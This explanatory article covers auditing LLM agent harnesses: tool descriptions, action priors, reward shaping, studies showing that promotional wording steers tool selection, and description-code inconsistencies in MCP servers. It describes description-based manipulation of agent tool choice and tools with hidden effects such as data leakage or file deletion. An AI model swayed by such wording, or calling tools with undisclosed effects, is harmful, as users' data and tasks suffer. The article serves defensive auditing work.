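# Auditing human-supplied structure in LLM agents: tool descriptions, action priors and reward shaping

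## Where people's choices enter an agent's planning

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop. The model produces an action, usually a call to a piece of software (a tool), receives the result as more text, and produces the next action. Engineers call everything around the model the harness, including the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the memory, the checks, and the code that turns the model's output into actions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, credits the spread of the recent shorthand "agent = model + harness" to articles that Trivedy wrote for the software company LangChain early in 2026. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives the example of the AI company Anthropic's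 coding product, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model.

The people who build an agent determine part of its planning in advance. They choose its tools, write the tool descriptions, forbid some actions, favour others, and decide what earns reward during training. These choices make up the agent's supplied structure. An auditor who wants to know why an agent did something has to examine all of them, but they are not all in the same place and cannot all be tested the same way.

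### A refund agent, step by step

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent with three tools: `lookup_order` returns an order's record, `issue_refund` sends money back to the customer's card, and `escalate` hands the conversation to a person. The shop's staff have written a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. It allows refunds only within thirty days of delivery and requires the agent to look up an order before refunding it. Each tool also has a description, with its name, its input schema (the inputs it takes and their types) and a sentence or two on what it does.

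A customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The harness joins the system prompt, the three descriptions and her message into one text and sends it to the model. The model generates a little reasoning and then a call, `lookup_order(4471)`. The call is only text, so nothing has happened in the shop yet. The harness recognises the call, queries the database and appends the result: one kettle, £38, delivered twelve days ago. It then sends the full text back to the model. The model generates `issue_refund(4471)`, and the harness makes the payment and appends a confirmation. On the third pass, the model writes a reply to the customer that contains no call, and the turn ends.

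Commercial agents run the same loop with more parts. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* puts this loop at the heart of every agent. According to InfoQ's summary (2026), Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, begins a turn with general rules, the available tools, and an input that mixes the user's message with project files and facts about the local machine. The user may therefore have typed very little of what the model reads. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds its system prompt from six modules, including usage conventions for each tool and behavioural rules. After every tool result, it checks whether the accumulated text has passed a threshold for compaction, so late in a long task the model may be working from a condensed history.

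The refund agent has a close counterpart in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates a shop and an airline and uses a second language model to play the customer. The shop has 115 tasks, 15 tools, seven of which can change the database, and a written rulebook that the agent must follow. *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains agents to talk with users, reproduces one version of that rulebook as a system prompt. The agent must authenticate each customer by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID, and it may transfer to a human only when a request is outside its powers. The benchmark has since gained a telecom domain and several corrections, but *J-tau* (2026) reports that some tasks are still unsolvable or have no single right answer.

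In *τ-bench*, Yao and colleagues wrote some restrictions into the tools' code and stated others only in the rulebook. If the agent tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the code returns an error. The airline's baggage allowances exist only as text, and the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. This matters for auditing because someone who read only the rulebook could not tell which restrictions the code enforces.

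### The policy as a probability

In the theory of sequential decisions, a *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that gives the agent's next action in each situation. (The *τ-bench* authors also call their rulebook a "policy", which is a different use of the word.) For an LLM agent it takes this form:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid p, D, q, h_t)$$

This is the probability of action $a_t$ at step $t$, given the system prompt $p$, the tool descriptions $D$, the user's request $q$ and the history $h_t$ of earlier calls and results. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same notation but includes the tool descriptions in $p$. Keeping $D$ separate makes it easier to say which piece of text an auditor has changed.

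Most current agents generate reasoning before they act. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) accordingly splits each step in two: the model first samples a reasoning trace $y$, and then an action given that trace. Writing $s$ for everything the model sees, the probability of an action is a sum over all the traces that could have come first:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s, y)$$

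Suppose an auditor rewrites the description of `issue_refund` but keeps the old reasoning in place and measures only how the final call shifts. This captures how the description affects the call given that reasoning, but misses how it affects the reasoning itself. Regenerating the reasoning as well is safer, because a description may have most of its effect by changing what the model reasons about.

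### Text and rules

Supplied structure can enter an agent's planning as text that the model reads, as a rule or prior that acts on its output, or as a reward that changed its weights. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, a 2026 paper on building harnesses automatically, distinguishes the first two in its inventory of harness parts. It lists prompts and tool descriptions separately from hooks, which are ordinary code that runs at fixed points around the model whatever the model generates.

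Text enters through $p$, $D$ and $h_t$. The choice of which tools to list also belongs here. Claude Code has about twenty tools, and Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* explains that the team sets a high bar for adding another because each one gives the model one more option to consider. An auditor can test the text by editing it and rerunning the agent. The shop's auditor could delete only the sentence about looking up orders first, then count how often the agent issues refunds without looking up the order.

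The auditor has to count results over many runs, because the same agent can act differently on the same task. Yao and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeds at a task on all of $k$ independent attempts, which they call pass^k. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% on all eight attempts. The instructions and database code were identical across attempts, so the variation came from random sampling in the agent's messages and the simulated customer's. Newer, more capable models also sample their output, so one changed transcript after one edit is weak evidence that the edit caused the change.

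A rule or prior acts after the model has produced its probabilities. Let $w(a,s)$ be a weight that the harness attaches to each action. The agent then acts according to

$$\mu(a \mid s) = \frac{w(a,s)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} w(a',s)\,\pi_\theta(a' \mid s)}$$

A weight of 0 forbids an action, equal weights leave the model's preferences unchanged, and any other weights shift them. Such a shift is one form of action prior, a preference over actions that the agent has before it considers the evidence of the particular task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on reading the kettle complaint the model gives probability 0.70 to refunding at once, 0.20 to looking up the order and 0.10 to escalating. A rule that forbids refunds before a lookup sets the refund's weight to 0, which raises the lookup to 0.67 and escalation to 0.33. A softer prior that doubles the lookup's weight gives 0.58,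 0.33 and 0.08, so the agent still refunds at once more than half the time.

Here the auditor can recompute the decision with all the weights equal. In the example, this would show that the model proposes an immediate refund seven times in ten, although the shop's logs contain no such refund, so the agent's good record is due to the rule. This test doesn't require editing the prompt, and for a single step it gives an exact answer if the harness has stored the model's probabilities. Otherwise, the auditor can estimate them by sampling the model's proposals repeatedly. After the first changed step, the two versions have different histories, so comparing their later behaviour again requires a rerun, preferably in a simulated shop.

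Rules of this kind take several forms. One is constrained decoding, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes as masking every token that would violate a grammar or schema, so that a malformed call cannot occur. *What makes a harness a harness* recommends running the sensitive parts of a task in ordinary code rather than trusting what the model says. Many checks reject a call after the model makes it and return an error message, as the payment check in *τ-bench* does. That message becomes part of $h_t$ and the model reads it at the next step, so one check can act both as a rule and as text. To separate the two effects, an auditor can keep the block and replace the message with a neutral one.

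### Reward

The remaining route runs through training, and following it requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and score. Its standard model is the *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for weights that maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards over an episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task:

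$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Two adjustments make this fit the refund agent. First, the agent never sees the full state, only what tool results and messages reveal about the shop's database and the customer's intentions. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, therefore use the *partially observable* version of the process. Second, we have to choose how much counts as one action. Yang and colleagues treat every token as an action, but a whole tool call or message is the natural unit for an audit of planning. There is less to decide about $\gamma$, since nearly all LLM training sets it to 1.

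In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses, and after that apply reinforcement learning. Everything after pretraining is *post-training*, and for agents this is now mostly reinforcement learning on tasks that use tools. The reward can include a *task reward*, which scores the outcome the designers want, such as a correct refund. It can also include a *shaping reward*, an extra score that guides learning, such as a small bonus for looking up the order first. Yang and colleagues describe shaping as a way to put prior knowledge and human preferences into the training signal, so shaping is supplied structure in the same sense as a sentence in the prompt.

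A widely used algorithm for this stage is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each task the model makes a group of $G$ attempts, and each attempt $i$ receives a total reward $R_i$. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each attempt, which measures how much better it did than its siblings:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

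An update makes actions more likely if their attempt had a positive advantage and less likely if it had a negative one, and a clipping term limits the size of each update. If two of four attempts at the kettle case succeed, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the model learns nothing from the rewards. Kim and colleagues note that GRPO assigns one advantage to all the steps of an attempt, so if a successful attempt includes a pointless second lookup, the update reinforces that lookup too.

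Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small bonus as much influence as the task reward. Suppose all four attempts fail, but two of them looked up the order first and collected a shaping bonus of 0.1. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. Within this group, the bonus affects the weights as strongly as the task reward did in the earlier case, even though it is one tenth the size. The size of each reward in a specification is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it shaped the agent.

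Neither of the earlier tests works for reward shaping, because the effect of the reward now lies in $\theta$, so there is no sentence to delete and no weight $w$ to set back. An auditor with access to the reward code can inspect it and find out what it favours by comparing the scores it gives to chosen transcripts, for example one where the agent follows the refund rules and one where it breaks them. To find out how the reward affected the agent, the auditor needs a second training run with the reward altered. This is affordable for small models. The main experiments of Kim and colleagues, on two open models of 3 and 7 billion parameters in a text simulation of household chores, covered 48 training configurations and took about 1,800 hours on Nvidia H200 processors. Large commercial models cost far more to train, and outsiders rarely have either the reward code or the means to repeat the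 run.

### Four questions to put to any supplied part

Suppose the description of `issue_refund` reads "Sends the full price to the customer's card. Use only after lookup_order." An auditor can ask whether this text changes the agent's behaviour (influence), whether it is true (accuracy), who or what produced it (provenance), and whether the behaviour it encouraged continues after someone removes the text (persistence). The answers vary independently. If the payment software deducts a £4 shipping fee, the first sentence is false, but it may still lead the agent to promise customers the full amount. The second sentence may be sensible advice but have no influence, because the agent would look up the order anyway.

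The test of accuracy depends on the kind of part. A tool description is accurate if it matches the tool's code. An instruction is neither true nor false, but it can rest on facts that can be checked, such as the length of the refund window. A reward is accurate if it matches what its designers wanted, and *τ-bench* provides a clear example of a mismatch. Its score for an episode is 1 if the final database matches the correct one and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score 1 after returning an item without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the rulebook requires. This shortcut is defensible for evaluation, but the same formula used as a training reward would not discourage the agent from skipping confirmation.

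Influence and persistence are the pair most likely to be confused, because the first experiment is the same for both. The auditor deletes the sentence about `lookup_order`, reruns the agent, and finds that it still looks up every order. The sentence may never have mattered, or it may have mattered during post-training, when the model was trained with the sentence in its context until the habit was stored in its weights. Deleting the sentence for the finished model cannot distinguish these explanations. Repeating the test on a copy of the model from before post-training helps. If the deletion changes the earlier copy's behaviour but not the later one's, absorption becomes the more likely explanation, though the reward alone could also have taught the habit during post-training. Only a training run without the sentence would settle which explanation is right.

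### Why "supplied" and "learned" overlap

All of this relies on a distinction between what people specified from outside and what the model learned. That distinction is rough because people wrote most of the text on which models pretrain, including many refund policies and software manuals. A model that looks up an order before refunding it, without being instructed to, may be following a convention that thousands of shop managers wrote down. Nobody supplied that convention specifically to this agent, and no file in the harness contains it.

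The effect of supplied text also depends on habits the model has already learned. Kim and colleagues tested the same set of harnesses on three models before any training on the chores. The richest harness had fuller tool descriptions, a list of the tools admissible at each moment and a note of what the agent was carrying. On the hardest chore, putting two objects in place, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini rose from 17.1% with the barest harness to 61.0% with the richest. The two small open models stayed at zero in most configurations. An auditor therefore has to measure the effect of a text again when the model changes, even if the prompt stays the same.

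Models now write harness text too. Engineers at Anthropic recommend using Claude Code to improve an agent's tools automatically against an evaluation, and they say tool descriptions deserve the same tuning as other prompts. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes agents that write parts of their own harness mid-task, inside a framework that people designed. A description that Claude Code wrote for the shop is still supplied structure for the refund agent, because it comes from outside the weights and an auditor can edit it and rerun the agent. But the auditor can't know whether the staff read the description closely, skimmed it, or accepted it because a test score went up, unless someone recorded this at the time.

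## How tool descriptions steer the choice of tool

The refund agent had one tool for each job, which made its choice easy. Many agents choose among overlapping tools, and the wording of a description can then determine whose program runs. Agents often get such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to outside software. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) reports that MCP has rapidly become a standard. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. A client inside the harness requests the server's list of tools and later passes on the model's calls.

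Anyone can publish an MCP server, so many servers do the same thing. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP*, examined records of 367,174 MCP tools and found 169 named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of input parameters.

### From the tool list to the call

Suppose the shop's agent gets its refund tool from an MCP server. When a session starts, the client asks the server what it offers and receives an entry like this for each tool:

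```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Sends the full price to the customer's card. Use only after lookup_order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Order number, e.g. 4471"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

These three fields make up the tool description, although many papers use "description" only for the second, the explanation in words. The code that issues the refund stays on the server. MCP harnesses combine the server's name with the tool's, as in `payments_issue_refund`, and put all the entries in the text the model reads. When the model generates a call, the harness can check its arguments against the schema before sending it to the server.

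This check matters even for strong models. In *Better Models*, Willison (2026) relays a developer's report that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes add invented fields when calling the edit tool in the Pi harness. Pi rejects the call and asks the model to retry. The developer had not seen this problem in older Claude models.

Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, describe a tool formally as a name, an explanation, a set of parameters and an executable function, and only the first three enter the model's probabilities. In the notation of the previous section, with $n_i$ for the name, $d_i$ for the explanation and $g_i$ for the schema of tool $i$, the descriptions are

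$$D = \big((n_1,d_1,g_1),\dots,(n_m,d_m,g_m)\big)$$

A tool's code does not appear in $D$, so it affects the policy only through the history $h_t$, once the agent has called the tool and read the result. Before calling either one, the model cannot tell apart two tools that have matching descriptions but different code. It may also strongly prefer one of two tools that run the same code if their descriptions differ.

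A harness could show the model a tool's code where the owner publishes it, but for some tools this would do little to help the model predict their behaviour. Hallinan and colleagues give the example of search engines, which even their creators cannot fully predict.

### Identical tools, different wording

In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much wording alone affects which tool a model chooses. They started from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simplest cases pair one user query with one suitable tool. They added a competing tool to each case, with an identical interface but an edited description. They ran every case twice, first with the edited tool listed before the original and then with it listed after.

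Running each test with the tools in both orders controls for position. If a model tends to call the first tool listed, an edit that does nothing will appear very effective when the edited tool is always listed first.

For each tool, Faghih and colleagues counted the cases in which the model called it at least once with correct arguments and never with incorrect ones. A model can use both tools or neither, so the two rates need not add up to 100%. The edits included:

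- assertive phrases urging the model to use the tool
- a claim that someone actively maintains it
- a usage example
- the name of a well-known company, such as Google or OpenAI
- numerical claims
- a longer or shorter text
- a more professional or more casual tone
- text in several languages.

Assertive phrasing had the largest effect of any single edit. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose tools described this way up to seven times as often. Claiming that a tool was maintained also had a strong effect, and the models consistently favoured tools whose descriptions mentioned company names. When Faghih and colleagues combined several edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both used the edited tools over ten times as much as the originals.

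A tenfold ratio can exaggerate how much the edited tool gained. If a model calls exactly one of two tools in each case, the ratio means that the edited tool gets about 91% of the calls and its competitor about 9%. Compared with an even split, the edited tool's use has less than doubled, but its competitor has lost about four fifths of its calls.

The team then tested the most effective edit of each type and the combined edit against one another on 17 models. These included open and proprietary models of several sizes, some trained to reason before answering. Assertive phrases and the combined edit did best overall. Claims of active maintenance were especially effective on proprietary models, while company names and numerical claims had subtler effects. Larger models and reasoning models were still susceptible. Faghih and colleagues conclude that descriptions are too loosely tied to what tools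 do, and suggest choosing tools based on records of their past performance.

Models can also have preferences that wording does not explain. *BiasBusters* (2025) tested seven models on choosing among equivalent tools from different providers. Some fixated on a single provider, and others favoured tools listed earlier. A tool's position in the list is separate from its description, so an auditor cannot assume that descriptions account for every choice.

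### Which part of the description matters

Faghih and colleagues edited only the explanation. Li and colleagues also varied the server name, the tool name and the schema, one at a time, on five models from 2026. The five tasks were everyday ones, such as sending an email or opening an issue in a code repository. Every candidate could do the job. They used a conditional logit model, a standard tool for analysing choices, to separate the effect of an edit from the effect of position:

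$$\Pr(Y=i)=\frac{\exp(\beta x_i+\gamma_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta x_j+\gamma_j)}$$

Here $Y$ is the position of the chosen tool, $x_i$ is 1 if the tool at position $i$ has one version of the text and 0 if it has the other, $\beta$ is the effect of the text, and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of position. Adding $\beta$ multiplies the odds of a choice by $e^\beta$.

The schema usually had the largest effect. Among estimates clearly different from zero, the median size was 3.82 for schemas and 1.48 for server names. In a choice between two tools, ignoring position, those values correspond to splits of about 98 to 2 and 81 to 19. Explanations that described the parameters or results raised selection in 21 of 30 task-model combinations and never clearly lowered it. Tool names had weak and inconsistent effects.

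The size of the schema effect depended heavily on wording. The models chose a tool in only 1% to 10% of runs when its recipient field was `recipient_id` and its competitor's was `to`, but in 35% to 51% when its field was `receiver`. This may have been a sensible inference, because the requests contained email addresses, which an ID field might not accept. Another pair of edits could have produced a different order, so the study doesn't show that schemas generally matter more than explanations. Li and colleagues also turned the models' reasoning off or set it to the minimum, whereas many deployed agents reason before they call a tool.

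### A paired-description test

Suppose the shop is considering a new description for `lookup_order` and wants to know how strongly it would attract calls. An auditor can run the same kind of comparison on that single description, as follows.

1. Register two copies of the tool that run the same code and have the same explanation and schema. Their names differ only in a random suffix, which the auditor reassigns between runs.
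2. Collect varied requests that require the tool, and run the agent 200 times, with copy A listed first in half of the runs and copy B first in the other half. Each copy should receive about 100 calls.
3. Change the explanation of copy A and nothing else, then repeat the 200 runs.
4. Count the calls to each copy, and report separately any run in which the agent called both or neither.

Suppose copy A receives 170 of the 200 calls, or 85%. The 95% interval (by Wilson's method, which suits proportions near 0 or 1) runs from about 79% to 89%, far above the expected 50%. A result of 110 calls (55%) would have been inconclusive, because chance produces shares from about 43% to 57% in most experiments of this size. These intervals treat the runs as independent. If the auditor uses the same 100 requests in both orders, resampling whole requests gives a safer interval.

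The auditor should also look at the two orders separately. Say copy A received 98 of 100 calls when listed first and 72 of 100 when listed second. For two tools, the effect of the text in the conditional logit model is the average of the two log-odds:

$$\beta=\tfrac12\left[\ln\frac{0.98}{0.02}+\ln\frac{0.72}{0.28}\right]\approx 2.42$$

The new text therefore multiplies the odds of a call by about 11. Half the difference between the same two terms gives the effect of position, about 1.47, so the agent would call the first of two identical tools 81% of the time. This breakdown also guards against a false negative. An agent that always calls the first tool on the list would call each copy exactly 100 times, and the totals alone would suggest that it is indifferent to the text. In some comparisons, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus chose purely by position, so Li and colleagues could not estimate an effect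 of the text.

A further 200 runs can show whether the new text's content matters or only its length. In these runs, copy A gets a sham control, which matches the new text in length and format but lacks its useful content. If copy A then receives 116 calls, or 58%, about 27 of the original 35 points come from the content of the new explanation.

The test measures preference between equally suitable tools, where wording can affect the choice most. It does not predict how often the refund agent would confuse `lookup_order` with `escalate`. To measure that, the auditor has to edit the real tool list and rerun the agent on the shop's own cases.

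### Flaws in public descriptions

The experiments so far used texts that researchers wrote or selected. The descriptions that developers publish are often poor. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the programmers' term "smell", a sign in code that something may be wrong, to MCP descriptions. They gathered 10,831 servers from public sites in March 2025 and extracted the tools' descriptions and the code behind them. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, compare the two and sort the problems into categories. This gave 18 kinds of smell, which the team grouped under four qualities that a good description should have.

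One experiment tested how descriptions affect tool selection. For each of ten types of server, a model wrote descriptions that were good or bad on one quality, while the code stayed the same. GPT-4o mini then chose among the variants on 1,000 queries.

| Quality | Most common smells (cases) | Selected when good | Selected when poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: what the tool is for and when to use it | Repeated tool name (7,894); confusing account of the function (3,572); no conditions for use (2,972) | 17.8% | 6.2% |
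| Accuracy: agreement with the code | Wrong parameter meaning (3,449); unclear boundaries (1,137) | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Completeness: parameters, results, side effects | Return values not described (3,093); parameters not described (1,285) | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Conciseness | Irrelevant detail (2,904); too many technical terms (467) | 10.6% | 9.1% |

The study's most striking figure, 73% of servers, comes from repeated tool names. Many developers use generic names such as `read_file`, which cause confusion only when an agent loads several servers at once. Harnesses that add the server's name to the tool's name reduce this confusion, and Li and colleagues found that tool names have little influence on which tool an agent chooses. The 3,449 wrong parameter meanings are more worrying, because an agent that relies on one will send the wrong value. However, GPT-4o mini did the initial comparison, so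 the counts depend on how it interpreted the code.

The result in the accuracy row may reflect the specific detail that accurate descriptions tend to contain. The model that chose among the tools had no access to the code, so it could not have chosen a description for being true. If detail explains the result, an equally detailed false description could do as well.

The effects also varied with the length and detail of the request. For short queries such as "Read file", functionality made a difference of 14.2 points and completeness 3.6. For long, detailed queries, the differences were 9.5 and 8.3 points. An audit that uses only detailed test requests may therefore underestimate how much an agent relies on a tool's statement of purpose when users write short ones.

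In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues took ten groups of five real servers that offered the same function and rewrote the description of one server in each group. The server with the new description was chosen 72% of the time on average, ranging from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. They compared this with the 20% that an even split would give, rather than with the same server's share before the rewrite, so the gain due to the new text could be larger or smaller than 52 points. The new descriptions were about as long as the originals, so length is unlikely to explain the result. These results come from one small, old model, though Li and colleagues found an effect in the same direction on newer ones.

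### Information and emphasis

One could argue that these results show no fault in the models. The description is the only evidence a model has about an unfamiliar tool, so a model that ignored its wording would have to choose at random. When two tools are identical, neither choice is a mistake. A person choosing between two otherwise equal products would also take the one whose maker promised to maintain it. On this view, the 85% result in the paired test shows only that the agent uses the descriptions developers write for it.

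Training should not remove a model's sensitivity to edits that add information about a tool. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, the request was to send an email with a copy to a second person, and only one tool's schema had a field for this. All five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second.

It is much weaker for edits that add only emphasis. An edit adds information if it makes a claim that is relevant to the request and would be false of some tools, such as "up to 500 recipients". It adds only emphasis if a developer could attach it to any tool, as with "world-class". Some edits fall in between. "Actively maintained" is a factual claim, but the model usually can't check it, and a developer can make it just as easily when it is false.

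*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested the effects of praise and verifiable specifications separately on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Each tool description had a functional core, an optional phrase of praise, an optional verifiable specification, and neutral filler to even out the length. A script confirmed that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of the choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A verifiable specification raised it about as much as a single superlative.

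To test whether praise does more than break ties, Wang added it to tools that could not do the job. Neither model ever chose a tool restricted to the wrong region or language, with or without praise. When a numerical limit made the tool unsuitable, such as a limit of 3 recipients for an email to 120 people, praise raised nano's choice of the incapable tool from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. Most of the failures came from cases that took some working out. Nano had the most trouble with a 300 MB file and limits of 5 MB and 2 GB, where it chose the incapable tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it.

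Wang separated numerical limits from other limits after seeing the data, and describes the main results as provisional until independent raters have judged the phrases. Larger models may also compare the numbers more reliably. An auditor can still use the pattern to extend the paired test, by giving the edited explanation to a copy of the tool that cannot perform the task, stating that limit plainly, and counting the calls again. If the model calls this copy more often with the edited explanation than with the original, the wording has overridden the stated limit.

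In the same experiments, presenting limits as separate fields, with no sales text, raised nano's choice of the capable tool from 49% to 88%. Nano chose correctly 84% of the time from prose without praise, so the fields helped mainly by reducing the effect of the praise. In an exploratory experiment on five models, a "Sponsored" label reduced the advantage of the promotional text by 26 to 34 points in four of them. A system prompt warning about commercial partners affected only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results suggest that a team that loads external tools would do better to remove the praise before the model reads it than to tell the model to be sceptical.

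### Descriptions that models write from experience

Developers can also have a model write the tool descriptions. The simplest methods work from existing text. EasyTool, for example, condenses long documentation into short instructions. Other methods, such as Play2Prompt and DRAFT, generate practice queries to test each tool separately, then revise its description based on the results.

Hallinan and colleagues built *OpaqueToolsBench* to test such methods on tools with missing or inadequate descriptions. They distinguish tools that could be documented but have not been from tools, such as search engines, that are too complex to describe fully in advance. The benchmark has three parts. In the first, adapted from the Berkeley leaderboard, they replaced the function names with meaningless ones and removed the documentation. In the second, the agent plays chess by choosing each turn among engines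 whose strength or speciality is unstated. In the third, it answers hard research questions with search tools that each cover an unstated part of a document collection.

The ToolObserver method alternates between two phases. In the first, the agent attempts whole tasks with the current tool descriptions. In the second, an editor model reads the transcripts, works out what each tool seems to do, and rewrites its description for the next round. When many training tasks share the same tools, the editor receives the transcripts in batches, along with the correct answers or a score. A second pass keeps the claims that recur across batches and drops those that seem specific to one. For tools that first appear at test time, the editor works from the current attempt alone, without the correct answer.

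Rewriting the descriptions with ToolObserver produced large gains where the missing facts were simple. When the descriptions gave real explanations of the tools but no information about parameters, the agents scored zero because they kept calling tools without arguments. The rewritten descriptions raised accuracy to 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the full original documentation. On the specialist chess engines, GPT-5 chose the best engine 23.5% of the time with the initial descriptions, 40.1% with the rewritten ones and 64.4% with accurate ones. On the research questions with the full set of search tools, rewriting the descriptions raised accuracy only from 21.8% to 22.1%, while accurate descriptions gave 27.8%.

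One of the failures shows that a rewriting method can introduce bias. When the engines differed in playing strength, Play2Prompt described the strongest engine vaguely and the second strongest clearly, and the agent then kept choosing the second strongest. An auditor who read only the finished prompt would see two ordinary descriptions and no sign that the more clearly described engine was the weaker one.

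A rewritten description can also be useful without resembling the human-written original, so measuring that resemblance is a poor substitute for testing the description. With both names and documentation removed, GPT-5 made correct calls 80% of the time with ToolObserver's descriptions and 44% with Play2Prompt's. Yet the GPT-5 version of ToolObserver scored lower for similarity in meaning to the original documentation, at 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for Play2Prompt.

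Provenance is harder to establish when a model rewrites tool descriptions. An auditor can ask an employee why she wrote "Use only after lookup_order", but if an editor model produced that sentence after reading two hundred transcripts and merging several drafts, there may be nobody to ask and no single transcript that explains it. The record would need to include the editor model and its version, the instructions it received, the transcripts and scores it saw, every intermediate draft, and the name of anyone who approved the result. The score matters because it influences the wording. If it counted how often agents used a tool rather than whether they completed their tasks, the editor could arrive at the assertive phrases that Faghih and colleagues tested without anyone having asked for them.

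At test time, the editor may revise a tool's description for a single request, and the agent then acts on that version. Unless the harness saves that version with the call, an auditor who later opens the tool's file will read a different text from the one the model had.

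## Checking tool descriptions against what the tools do

After recovering the exact description that the model read, the auditor next checks whether it is true. No part of MCP compares a tool's description with its code. Wording alone can lead agents to choose a tool for most calls, so a false description can lead them to use it for work that it does badly or differently from what they expect.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define the problem in terms of functionality and effects. A tool's functionality, $\Phi$, is the task it performs for the caller. Its effects, $\Psi$, are the changes it makes to its surroundings, such as files written or data sent elsewhere. A tool has a *description-code inconsistency* if

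$$\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}} \;\;\text{or}\;\; \Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}}$$

A tool's description is inconsistent with the tool if the claimed functionality differs from the actual functionality, or if the tool has an effect that the description does not disclose. The description must claim neither more nor less functionality than the tool has, but it may warn of effects the tool does not have, such as a log entry it never writes.

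By this definition, the description of `issue_refund` is inconsistent if the payment software deducts a £4 fee. The definition does not cover the description's advice to use the tool only after `lookup_order`.

### Seven ways to get a file search wrong

Shi and colleagues divide these inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate them all with a file-search tool. The first four concern functionality and the last three effects.

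| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Search local files by name | Searches local files and cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed functionality | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
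| Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | Indexes the entire disk, then searches |
| State mutation | Search local files by name | Opens the folder to every user of the machine, then searches |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server |

Ambiguity differs from the other faults because an ambiguous description can be true. "Process local files" is true of the search tool, but it would also be true of a tool that deleted the files, so the model cannot tell what a call will do. An auditor can spot this fault without seeing any code.

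The subtypes can overlap. If a search includes cloud storage but its description doesn't mention it, the tool has an extra function and also sends the user's query off the machine. Shi and colleagues counted each case under one primary subtype.

Taken literally, the definition would count many harmless tools as inconsistent with their descriptions. In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that looks up a user's profile and also updates the time of last access. That update is an undeclared change to a database, but few people would call the description misleading. Any count of inconsistencies therefore depends on how large an omission must be to count as one.

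### How DCIChecker compares text with code

To find inconsistencies at scale, Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, which reads the code of Python servers without running it. It works as follows.

1. **Recover the description.** The program searches for the four usual ways of registering a tool in Python. In one of them, the developer writes no separate explanation, and MCP's software kit uses the function's docstring, a note that programmers normally write for one another.
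2. **Collect the code.** Starting from the tool's main function, the program follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It separately lists calls that could have side effects, such as network requests and file deletions, with their arguments where the code fixes them in advance.
3. **Ask whether the two agree.** A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the description and the code and judges whether they are consistent. If they are not, it names the subtype.
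4. **Ask whether they conflict.** In a separate query, the same model looks for inconsistencies in the same material and again gives a label.
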